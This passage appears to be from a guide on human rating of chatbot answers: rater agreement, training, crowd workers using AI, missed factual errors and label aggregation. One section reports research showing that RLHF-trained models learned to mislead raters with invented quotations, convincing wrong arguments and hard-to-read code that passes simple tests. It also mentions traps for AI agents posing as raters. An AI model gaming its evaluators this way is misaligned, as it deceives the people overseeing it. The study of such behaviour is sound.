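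The median weighted kappa between two specialists was 0.58. Between the specialists' median rating and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.60, and between their median rating and the crowd's it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its table works out to 0.33.) The median of three ratings is steadier than any one person's, so it is easier to agree with, and the model's slightly higher figure does not mean it outdid the specialists. The crowd was also compared with the median, so its 0.33 is even weaker relative to the specialists' 0.58 than it appears.

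Crowd raters also gave higher average ratings than the specialists on 18 of the 21 questions. In one dataset, the specialists judged some supporters dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd rater thought the supporter had validated the other person's feelings or shown understanding.

Kumar and colleagues nevertheless do not treat the specialists' labels as ground truth. The specialists agreed well about visible acts, such as giving practical advice (0.77), but poorly about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of someone's feelings (0.29). Kumar and colleagues consider these disagreements reasonable, so they compare a model's agreement with the specialists to the specialists' agreement with each other, and don't count every difference as the model's mistake.

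In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, the crowd agreed with these recipients more (median kappa 0.33) than the specialists did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the recipients were both being polite. They may be right, but the recipients are still the best judges of whether they felt understood.

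The study also has indirect evidence on training. The raters for one dataset had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice labels. Their agreement with the specialists on the three questions was 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, while the median for the other three crowds was between 0.19 and 0.35. Kumar and colleagues stress that training did not close the gap, citing the question on which the trained raters' agreement with the specialists was 0.51 and the specialists' agreement with each other was 0.76. But on the other two questions, the trained raters agreed with the specialists more than the specialists typically agreed with each other. The conversations and rating scales differed between datasets, so this is only a hint that an hour of training is worth paying for.

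### Repeating a factuality study

*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2022 study in which August and colleagues evaluated 300 computer-written definitions of scientific terms. The repeat was part of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories redo one another's human evaluations to see whether the results hold. Two doctoral students in psychology said whether each definition contained incorrect information and, if so, scored how serious the error was from 1 to 4. In the 2022 study, the raters were authors on the paper.

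Agreement on whether a definition was wrong fell from an alpha of 0.59 to 0.47, and agreement on severity fell from 0.55 to 0.13. The comparison between the three systems that wrote the definitions changed even more. The table shows the share of each system's definitions that both raters marked as wrong.

| System | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

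In 2022 the SVM reranker looked far more accurate than DExperts. In 2025, with the same definitions and question, the three systems were nearly equal in accuracy.

Florescu and colleagues then recruited people who knew the subjects. Two medical students rated the 174 definitions of medical terms, and a physics student and a doctoral-level physicist rated the 42 from physics. The medical pair reached an alpha of 0.68 on whether a definition was wrong, and the physics pair reached 0.79.

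The physics figure is weak evidence. The paper's percentages imply that both raters rejected 39 of the 42 definitions, both accepted two, and they disagreed about one. One more disagreement, over either of the two definitions they both accepted, would have lowered alpha to 0.48. The medical result is based on many more items, but the paper compares it with the psychologists' agreement on all 300 definitions, and the medical terms may have been easier to agree about.

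Greater agreement also doesn't show that the specialists were right. One rater with specialist training explained that medical information has to be "complete, very clear and precise", so some of the extra rejections may reflect a stricter standard. Florescu and colleagues conclude that only experts should evaluate scientific definitions, but one pair of raters per field is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

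The psychologists may have lacked time as much as knowledge. Their instructions were to search the internet when unsure, and they did so for some biology and chemistry terms. The researchers based the fee on an estimated six hours of work, but the students reported taking about three, or 36 seconds per definition.

### Knowing the subject and checking a source

The raters' instructions included the false definition "Acanthoma is a type of skin cancer" as an example. A medical student may know that an acanthoma is benign and reject the definition. A psychologist could look that up in a minute, but only if she doubted the definition. Subject knowledge helps a rater see what needs checking and understand technical sources, but searching well and comparing a claim closely with the results are separate skills.

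Knowledge of a subject can even make rating harder. A medical student asked only whether a passage supports a claim has to set aside what she knows, even if she thinks the passage is wrong to call acanthoma a cancer.

Raters still need background knowledge when they are given the source. Łajewska and Balog (2023), in *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*, had crowd raters highlight the parts of a passage that answered a question. Raters struggled with unfamiliar topics, and several said that they needed background knowledge to tell when a passage did not answer the question. Raters also recorded how confident they were, but confidence had no significant relationship with agreement. Łajewska and Balog suspect that it mostly reflected familiarity with the topic.

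Crowd raters are therefore a reasonable choice when everything they need is on the screen and the developer wants an ordinary reader's reaction, provided that several people judge each item and the developer uses hidden tests to remove careless raters. Comparing claims with a passage or marking named behaviours takes practice, so trained raters are safer for these tasks. Subject experts are worth their cost when other raters could not understand the source or suspect the error. Experts are scarce in some fields, and even doctors brought in to settle disputed medical labels disagree, so developers may do best to reserve experts for test items and hard cases.

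### From qualification to payment

Past approval is a weak filter for choosing raters. Wu and Aji's crowd workers had near-perfect approval records but were still unreliable. It is better to test candidates on a sample of the real work. Łajewska and Balog's qualification test included instructions, worked examples, a quiz and ten passages to highlight. Twenty people finished it, and they hired the 15 with the best results.

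The next step is practice with feedback. Each of Łajewska and Balog's raters received comments on their test answers and could ask questions. A calibration round, in which everyone labels the same few items and compares reasons, is useful at this stage because it exposes gaps in both the instructions and the raters' understanding. Discussions with their raters led Łajewska and Balog to write longer guidelines with a list of tricky cases.

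Training continued during the job. The work went out in daily batches of about 46 passages, with three raters on each. After every batch, one of the researchers reviewed some of the passages on which raters had disagreed, discussed mistakes with individual raters, and sent general advice to everyone. The raters also debated hard cases in a group chat.

This coaching seems to have taught the raters to agree with each other without bringing them closer to the experts. Of all the text that any of the three raters highlighted, all three highlighted 38%, compared with 25% for three trained PhD students in a pilot. The raters' overlap with the PhD students' highlights was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for MTurk workers in the pilot who had Amazon's "master" badge for good past work but none of this coaching. Łajewska and Balog take the result as a sign of high quality, and it may be,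 since several different highlights can be correct. But a group chat can also spread one person's mistaken reading to everybody.

Hidden items with verified answers guard against unreliable labels. *INSPIRED* (2020) describes a dataset of conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Crowd raters marked the recommender's strategies, such as offering a personal opinion or encouragement. Each rater received a tutorial and ten conversations. Experts had already labelled one of the ten, and the researchers dropped raters who scored below 0.60 on it. To test this threshold, they ran a batch in which experts had labelled all ten. Raters who scored above 0.60 on the test conversation agreed with the experts at 0.77 on the rest.

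Testing the pass mark is good practice, and few projects seem to do it. But this test is short, since it uses one conversation with about 18 of the recommender's remarks to label. If the score were simple accuracy, someone who gets half of all labels right would pass about a quarter of the time. Spreading test items through the whole job gives a better estimate of how well each rater labels and catches raters who become careless later. A test works best when raters can't tell which conversation is the test, and the paper doesn't report whether they could.

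The next step is to review the work of outliers, meaning raters who are unusually fast or who often disagree with the others, before deciding whether to reject it. In Łajewska and Balog's pilot, workers with the master badge took a median of 63 seconds per passage, compared with 182 for ordinary MTurk workers, yet the master workers' highlights were much closer to the experts'. On factual claims, a rater who disagrees with everyone else may be the only one who checked details such as dates.

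None of these studies varied pay while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much pay matters. But a fixed fee per item makes every extra search unpaid work, and Łajewska and Balog's $2 bonus for finishing a batch within 24 hours rewarded speed. Hourly pay, or a fee based on how long careful raters take in a pilot, reduces the temptation to guess.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

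A rater who pastes the task into a chatbot replaces a human label with a model's, and the developer may never know. If the chatbot resembles the system under test, it may also make the same mistakes. Hidden test items offer little protection because a chatbot can often answer them correctly.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first estimate of how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked MTurk workers to summarise abstracts and, using keystroke records and software that detects machine-written text, estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand over to a model, and they caution that other tasks may differ.

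The recruitment platform matters too. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025, with about 50 people in each condition. Suspected use of language models in written answers was under 10% on Prolific, a recruitment site for research studies, and over 80% on MTurk. They had no confirmed cases to check their detection methods against.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed workers' use of ChatGPT more directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and that share did not rise over time.

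That is reassuring about Prolific, but less so about rating jobs. The submissions were for research studies, and most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and checking facts takes a long time. Multiple-choice forms don't prevent AI assistance, because about half of the assisted submissions included ratings, choices or exact answers. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions.

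Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. In a pool of 15 raters who share the work equally, one worker who relies heavily on AI could affect up to 7% of the labels. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend tracking workers across studies instead of checking each response alone.

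Measures to stop raters from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but there had been little to begin with. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the data. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), as Xu and Malkin summarize it, found that blocking paste and showing the questions as images reduced the use of language models but did not eliminate it.

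Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text. This works better for surveys than for grounding labels, because a rater who clicks "supported" types nothing, and a careful rater will leave the page to search and may paste in a quotation.

Some AI agents can operate a web browser and complete the whole task. Those that Xu and Malkin tried often said they were AI and declined to answer, but a dishonest rater might be able to get around this. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes traps for such agents in a study of chatbot ratings. They included a button that people couldn't see but an agent could detect, and hidden keywords that the researchers later searched for in the chat logs.

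Test items that popular chatbots get wrong may be a more promising way to catch raters who merely consult a chatbot. Anyone can miss one of these items, but if a rater repeatedly makes the same mistakes as a particular chatbot, the developer should probably talk to them.

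## Errors that raters miss, and what misleads them

Qualification tests and hidden items catch raters who aren't trying, but they help less with raters who read every line and still miss factual errors. Such misses seem to be normal when an answer is long and mostly right.

### One error in five

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured this with 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. For 140 of the answers, they had told the chatbot to insert a factual error. The twenty first-pass raters were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. Raters judged the accuracy of each answer as a whole, then checked it section by section, split at line breaks. At least two raters checked each of 1,741 sections that contained claims.

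Two raters who read the same section gave it the same label 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15. In 82% of the pairs both raters found nothing wrong, and in 2% both found an error. When one rater flagged a section, a second rater also flagged it only 23% of the time. Raters unanimously found an error in only six sections.

Low agreement alone doesn't show whether the raters were missing errors or raising false alarms. To find out, Cecil and Freedman treated the labels as leads to follow up, and added more leads from an LLM judge, GPT-5, whose prompt described errors as rare and asked it to be very confident before reporting one. Adjudicators (people who decide items on which earlier labels conflict) then reviewed 834 sections. The first-pass raters had disagreed about 402 of them, and only the judge had flagged another 389. A further 35 should have contained an inserted error that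 neither the raters nor the judge had found. In the last 8, the raters had flagged an error and the judge had not.

Both general practitioners and fact-checkers adjudicated every section. The general practitioners, at $130 an hour, answered from what they already knew, while the fact-checkers, at $30 an hour, had to find evidence. The table shows how the first-pass raters and the judge scored against three sets of reference labels.

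| Reference labels | One first-pass rater (precision / recall) | GPT-5 judge (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first-pass raters agreed | – | 2% / 83% |
| Those, plus the doctors' decisions | 87% / 21% | 90% / 71% |
| Those, plus the fact-checkers' decisions | 75% / 20% | 90% / 80% |

A first-pass rater's flags were mostly right, but each rater found only about a fifth of the errors.

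The judge's flags were the same in all three rows, and only the labels used to score them changed. The first reference set had 1,339 sections and six errors. The judge caught five of the six, but a precision of 2% implies that it flagged between 200 and 330 sections. Nearly every flag therefore counted as a false alarm, because no rater had seen an error there. The adjudicators read those sections and confirmed most of the flags, so a developer with only the first set of labels would have discarded a useful detector. The adjudicators' decisions also added the disputed sections, which the first set had left out and many of which contained errors.

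The 90% is a little high because the adjudicators had reviewed this judge's own flags. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times without having anyone review its new flags. Median precision fell to 82% against the doctors' reference set and 81% against the fact-checkers', with recall at 67% and 74%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had similar precision but lower recall, at 59% and 65%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody has reviewed. Even the lowest of these recall figures is nearly three times a first-pass rater's, though the judge also missed errors that people caught.

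### How far to trust the adjudicators

Two adjudicators from the same profession reviewed some of the sections. Doctors agreed with each other 81% of the time (alpha 0.05) and fact-checkers 67% (alpha about 0.15). Most of these sections contained errors, which lowers alpha, as explained earlier, but 67% is low even as raw agreement. Agreement between the two professions was 0.18 on κx, a statistic for comparing groups. The judge agreed more with each profession than the two professions did with each other, at 0.23 with the doctors and 0.40 with the fact-checkers.

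The doctors' procedure also made it easy to confirm an error. A doctor who at first saw no error, or wanted to do more research, read the comments from the raters and the judge and then answered again, "assuming the comments are correct". Doctors reported an error in 65% of their first judgments and in another 20% after reading the comments, so nearly a quarter of their error decisions depended on comments they had been told to assume were correct. Even if all of those decisions were wrong and the first-pass raters had rightly passed every one of the sections, the raters' recall would still rise only from 21% to about 28%.

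Raters missed some errors because their instructions set a different standard from the doctors'. The first-pass instructions excluded reference checking, while the doctors' instructions listed a non-existent publication as an example of a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that the doctors judged wrong had a comment about citations. But in 35% of their first judgments, the doctors found an error serious enough to hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

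Nearly all the adjudicated sections had already been flagged, so they were not a random sample. Apart from the 35 with inserted errors, nobody reviewed the sections that the raters and the judge had all passed. Those 35 suggest that the raters and the judge all miss some errors, so the raters' true recall may be below 20%. Adjudicating a few hundred unflagged sections would have helped.

Cecil and Freedman also tried the method on MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Doctors reviewed 124 sections on which the judge and the published labels disagreed. In 65 of them, the judge had flagged an error where MedExpert's raters had found none, and the doctors agreed with the judge on 51 (78%). In the other 59, the judge had missed an error recorded in MedExpert, and the doctors upheld only 32 of those errors. The published labels therefore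 seem to contain false alarms as well as omissions, at least by the new doctors' standard, which was broader than MedExpert's focus on clinical harm. One error that MedExpert's raters missed was about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus, and would probably hurt nobody. Another was about how much bleeding is normal after the test, and could cause harm.

A developer can look for the same problem by counting how often a second rater repeats the first one's flags, then having someone check what a judge finds in the sections that the raters passed. The best-supported remedy is to pool flags from several people and a judge before adjudicating, because each finds errors that the others miss. Requiring raters to look for a source may also help. The AI researchers and students, who had to find at least one source for each answer, had recall of 37% and 22% against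 the doctors' reference set, compared with 12% for the medical professionals, who could rely on memory. But the groups checked different sections and Cecil and Freedman didn't assign them at random, so the requirement may not explain the difference.

### What an overall score leaves out

The first-pass raters' overall ratings correlated only loosely (−0.39) with the errors in the sections. When every section of a short answer contained an error, these raters most often rated the answer fully accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues found milder leniency, with raters passing summaries that were mostly supported.

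Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked how much each kind of error affects an overall score. One group of crowd raters checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Raters marked whether a response:

- was harmful
- had language mistakes
- went beyond what a chatbot can do
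- repeated itself
- refused a reasonable request
- ignored formatting instructions
- was irrelevant
- was factually wrong
- misrepresented the request
- contradicted itself

A separate group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. On a subset with extra labels, agreement measured by Gwet's AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. AC1 tends to be high when a fault is rare, so 0.64 is not very reassuring.

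Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that estimates how much each error lowers the overall score and drops errors that add too little to the prediction. Six of the ten errors lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Harmful responses and language mistakes had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of responses had either. The students in Finch and colleagues' study also gave little weight to factual errors when they rated their own conversations.

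The low weight on factual errors could come partly from the labels. If raters miss many errors, the responses marked "accurate" include many inaccurate ones, which shrinks the apparent penalty for being wrong. Refusals are easy to spot, so their penalty shows up in full. The regression can't distinguish people who don't mind errors from people who don't notice them, and there are probably some of both.

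Developers can detect the problem by collecting error labels and overall scores from different people, as Hosking and colleagues did. To fix it, developers could have raters check for errors before giving an overall score. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the raters who had just checked for errors, and those scores followed nearly every kind of error more closely. But the scores and error labels would have matched better anyway because they came from the same people. Collecting separate factual labels, as suggested earlier for training, is safer.

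Asking separate questions doesn't fully protect the factual labels either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different request. Over 97% of the time, raters scored it below the response beside it. But they also marked these mismatched responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the request, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of it. The raters' low opinion of the whole response seems to have affected their judgment of each specific fault, which is the same halo effect that appeared in the recommender studies.

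Pairing responses with the wrong requests is an easy way to test for this fault, because a rater's factual error rate should stay the same when the request changes. The remedy with some support is to have raters judge smaller pieces. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, doctors gave other physicians' answers much higher correctness scores when they judged one sentence at a time.

### Confident wording

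Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters trust confident answers more, so they ran a second experiment with 1,500 responses. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. Crowd raters marked the errors, and the researchers carefully labelled about 60 responses of each type. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

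| Hidden instruction | Crowd | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found eleven times as many. In the cautious responses, the researchers found less than twice as many as the crowd. If the researchers' labels are right, a developer who used the crowd's labels to choose between the two styles would have picked the less accurate one. Complex language made little difference to the crowd.

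The researchers' labels have weaknesses too. Their percentages correspond to about 14 faulty responses out of 57 authoritative ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones, and with counts this small the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed more than the tone, since the cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Developers could run a cleaner experiment with their planted errors by putting the same false claim in a confident sentence and a hedged one, then comparing how often raters catch it.

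All the models in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier, and it seems no one has directly repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer work on readers is consistent with its results. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models express too much confidence in all five languages it tested. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, which should have protected readers, but bilingual readers were more inclined to disregard the Japanese hedges, and the two effects cancelled out. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the words models use to express confidence are an unreliable guide to whether the answer is right, so raters can't treat tone as evidence either.

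Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, motivated raters, but they didn't test whether such raters resist a confident tone. The closest evidence comes from Wu and Aji's study, where graduates took more time than crowd workers and were far better at telling correct answers from fluent wrong ones. Giving raters a list of plainly worded claims would remove the confident tone, which is a sensible precaution but still needs a direct test.

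### Citations that don't support the claim

A link beside a sentence suggests that somebody has checked it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether people look beyond the presence of a link. Visitors to a public website asked questions, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots that could search the web, and voted for the one they preferred. The site collected about 12,000 votes over seven weeks.

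Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model, in which a positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model fetch the cited pages and classify each page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. The coefficient for irrelevant citations was 0.27, almost as high as the 0.29 for supporting ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, one more unit of either raises an even chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

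Voters therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as good ones. But this is a correlation, and answers with more citations may have been better in ways that the model didn't capture. For many of the "irrelevant" citations, the page covered a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond its source, so a voter would have had to open the page and read it closely to notice the problem. These voters were unpaid and were asking questions for their own reasons, so they had no obligation to check.

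On *SciArena*, a similar site run by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), researchers compared answers based on the scientific literature and behaved differently. They favored answers with supporting citations and marked down those with irrelevant or contradicting ones, while the number of citations had little effect.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons. A standard increase in an answer's number of citations relative to its rival lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The analysis held variety constant, so "more citations" largely meant citing the same papers again, which may be why the effect was negative. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, experts penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the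 reference list. Raters can spot this clerical fault without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that the experts checked whether the sources supported the answers.

The researchers knew their subjects and could open the cited papers, while Search Arena let anyone vote and ask about any topic. Either difference could explain the contrast. Still, the contrast suggests that raters who can understand the sources, and are willing to open them, are less swayed by the presence of many links. To test its own labels, a developer can have someone check a few hundred citations and see whether the unsupported ones raise an answer's score. If they do, raters should judge each citation separately with the "According to P, s" test, and the developer should use those judgments instead of a general impression of trustworthiness.

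### What a model learns from these labels

If raters reward confidence, length and citations more reliably than accuracy, a model trained on their labels can raise its score by becoming more convincing. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, the only model in their comparison that they knew had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot against a reward model. Its answers sounded more assertive than those of other models that raters thought equally good. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

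Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing models before and after training. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of close reading, who could also see the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Both tasks had answer keys, and raters earned more for correct judgments.

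Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots. There weren't enough human labels for programs, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the answer key, which imitated the few simple tests that raters had written in a pilot.

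Raters approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. The table gives the false-approval rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accepted) on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It also gives the share of all judgments that were mistaken.

| Task and source of reward | False approvals, before → after | All mistaken judgments, before → after |
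|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The raters in the first row did worse than chance, since tossing a coin would produce 50% mistaken judgments. Their effort hadn't dropped. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. Most individual raters got worse, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

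The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programs were harder to read, which led raters to test them instead of following the logic. Some wrong programs passed every one of a rater's three to five tests, though the model had never seen those tests.

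The three-minute time limit matters because a passage of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) is about 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Raters had to rely on the model's argument, and they were wrong over 40% of the time even before training. The experiment shows what happens when raters can't check properly, and raters with enough time might be harder to mislead. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests will naturally get better at passing them. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Raters judged only the whole answer, so we don't know whether finer labels would have helped.

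When Wen and colleagues trained models with the answer key as the reward, the models became more accurate, and raters accepted their wrong answers far less often. The training method was the same, so the problem seems to come from labels that reward answers for looking right.

Later papers that cite the experiment try to address the problem without an answer key. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate. AI assistants could also point out possible errors to raters. Examining the model's internal activity looks less promising so far. Wen and colleagues tried a detector of this kind that had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage it, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

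A developer can detect the fault by checking whether approval rises after training while verified accuracy does not. This requires scoring the model before and after training on questions whose answers specialists have settled without a time limit. Spot checks don't reliably reveal the fault, because the developer reading the samples is as easy to persuade as the raters.

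## Combining labels when raters disagree

Specialists can settle a few hundred test questions, but a training set may have thousands of items with conflicting labels. The best way to turn those labels into something a model can learn from depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Slips, unclear questions and real differences

Raters disagree for three main reasons. A rater may make a mistake, such as misreading a line. The question or the item may be unclear, so that two careful raters answer different questions. Or raters may understand both the same way and still judge the item differently.

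*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses fact-checking to illustrate some reasons why labels differ. A rater who calls the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true one day and false another has made a mistake. The paper's other example, a claim that a recent study "proves that coffee cures depression", is less clear. One rater could call it false because coffee doesn't cure depression, and another could call it unverifiable because it doesn't name the study.

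Asking raters to label the same item again a few weeks later, without showing them their first answer, catches most slips but not mistakes a rater makes consistently. In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, a rater who lacks medical knowledge twice wrongly rejects a claim about vitamin D and fractures. The next step is therefore to ask raters for their reasons, which show whether they relied on different facts or read the question differently. Raters can then judge each other's reasons. A rater who withdraws their own label after reading another rater's reason had probably made a mistake. If a rater finds both reasons sensible, the item has more than one defensible label.

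### Asking raters whether they stand by their labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset this way for natural language inference (NLI), a task much like grounding. A rater reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Four raters trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 items, with more than one label allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, for a total of 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, all four judged whether each reason made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still judged their own reason to make sense.

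In one item, four raters read a passage saying that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and a statement saying they can cost as much as $5. One rater thought the statement followed from the passage, but all four later rejected that rater's reason. Two answered "neither" because the passage gives no maximum price, and all four accepted their reasons. The fourth answered "contradiction", seeing a conflict between 5 cents and $5, but later withdrew the label, although two of the other raters found the reason sensible. "Contradiction" is therefore an error according to the rater who chose it, but valid according to most of the other raters.

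The raters withdrew 129 of the 878 different labels they had given to the items, or 15%. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 without the labels that their own authors rejected, and was 0.69 for the labels that peers accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels leaves the ones people agree on. Even the peer-approved labels averaged 1.28 per item, so some disagreement survived. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items that had already divided earlier raters, so disagreement is probably rarer in ordinary data.)

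Disagreement with the majority was weak evidence that a label was wrong. Of the 100 labels that the fewest raters supported, 42 were errors by this definition. That is nearly three times the overall rate, but deleting all 100 would have removed more defensible labels than errors.

With this method, a rater who misunderstands the subject will stand by a wrong label, and one who lacks confidence may abandon a correct one after reading the others' reasons. The method is also slow. Each rater spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per item for the four raters combined. Most developers could use it only for a test set or a sample of disputed items.

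Raters' reasons are useful even without a second round. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that two raters who gave the same type of reason usually gave the same label. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of their responses, so most of the variation came from people with clear but different opinions. This variation appeared even on items that earlier raters had labelled unanimously.

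Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr judgments to see whether the disagreement came from the items or the people. It is reasonable to assume one right answer per item if some items confuse everyone and raters otherwise behave alike, but there may be several right answers if certain raters consistently accept each other's reasons. They estimated a standard deviation of 1.08 for differences in how readily individuals accepted a reason, 0.97 for differences between items, and 0.48 for differences between particular pairs of raters. They conclude that VariErr better fits the case with several right answers. That conclusion seems too strong, since a person who accepts more reasons may simply be lenient, and the pairs, which are the best sign of a shared outlook, varied only half as much as the items. The result is also tentative because there were only four raters. Chew and colleagues acknowledge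 that two raters can agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

### What majority vote can and can't fix

Majority vote works well against accidental errors if raters make them independently. If five raters are each right 75% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25², or 26%. The chance that exactly four are right is 40%, and the chance that all five are right is 24%. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time.

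Taking the majority vote of human raters can improve accuracy only modestly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority vote, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

One likely reason is that some sentences were harder than others. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on two thirds of the items and 45% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 75%, but a majority of five is right on 99% of the easy items and only 41% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. Voting slightly lowers accuracy on the hard items because most raters get them wrong. Adding more raters eventually lowers overall accuracy too. With a very large crowd, it would fall to 67%, below a single rater's 75%,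 because the majority would be right on every easy item and wrong on every hard one.

The study provides some evidence that the sentences varied in difficulty. On the 280 sentences where an AI checker was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with about 82% on the others.

Raters also share errors. If the top search result for a claim is wrong, most people who search for it will make the same mistake, and the majority vote will be wrong. Some of the shortfall may also come from the scoring. Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate" and "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Some of the reference labels may also be wrong, in which case a correct majority is scored as incorrect.

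Majority vote is particularly bad at finding rare errors. Cecil and Freedman's raters each found only about a fifth of the errors in medical answers. If three such raters work independently, at least two will flag a given error only about 10% of the time, so a majority vote finds about half as many errors as one rater alone. At least one of the three will flag 49% of the errors, which is another reason to pool the flags and adjudicate them instead of taking a vote.

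### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Some raters deserve more weight than others, but a developer often doesn't know which ones. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way of estimating the raters' error rates and the right answers together. According to *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), many researchers still treat it as the baseline for combining crowd labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, describes the procedure in four steps, which look like this for factual claims:

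1. Guess the right label for each claim, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate how often each rater flags the claims that contain errors and how often they flag the ones that don't. Also calculate how common errors are.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim contains an error.
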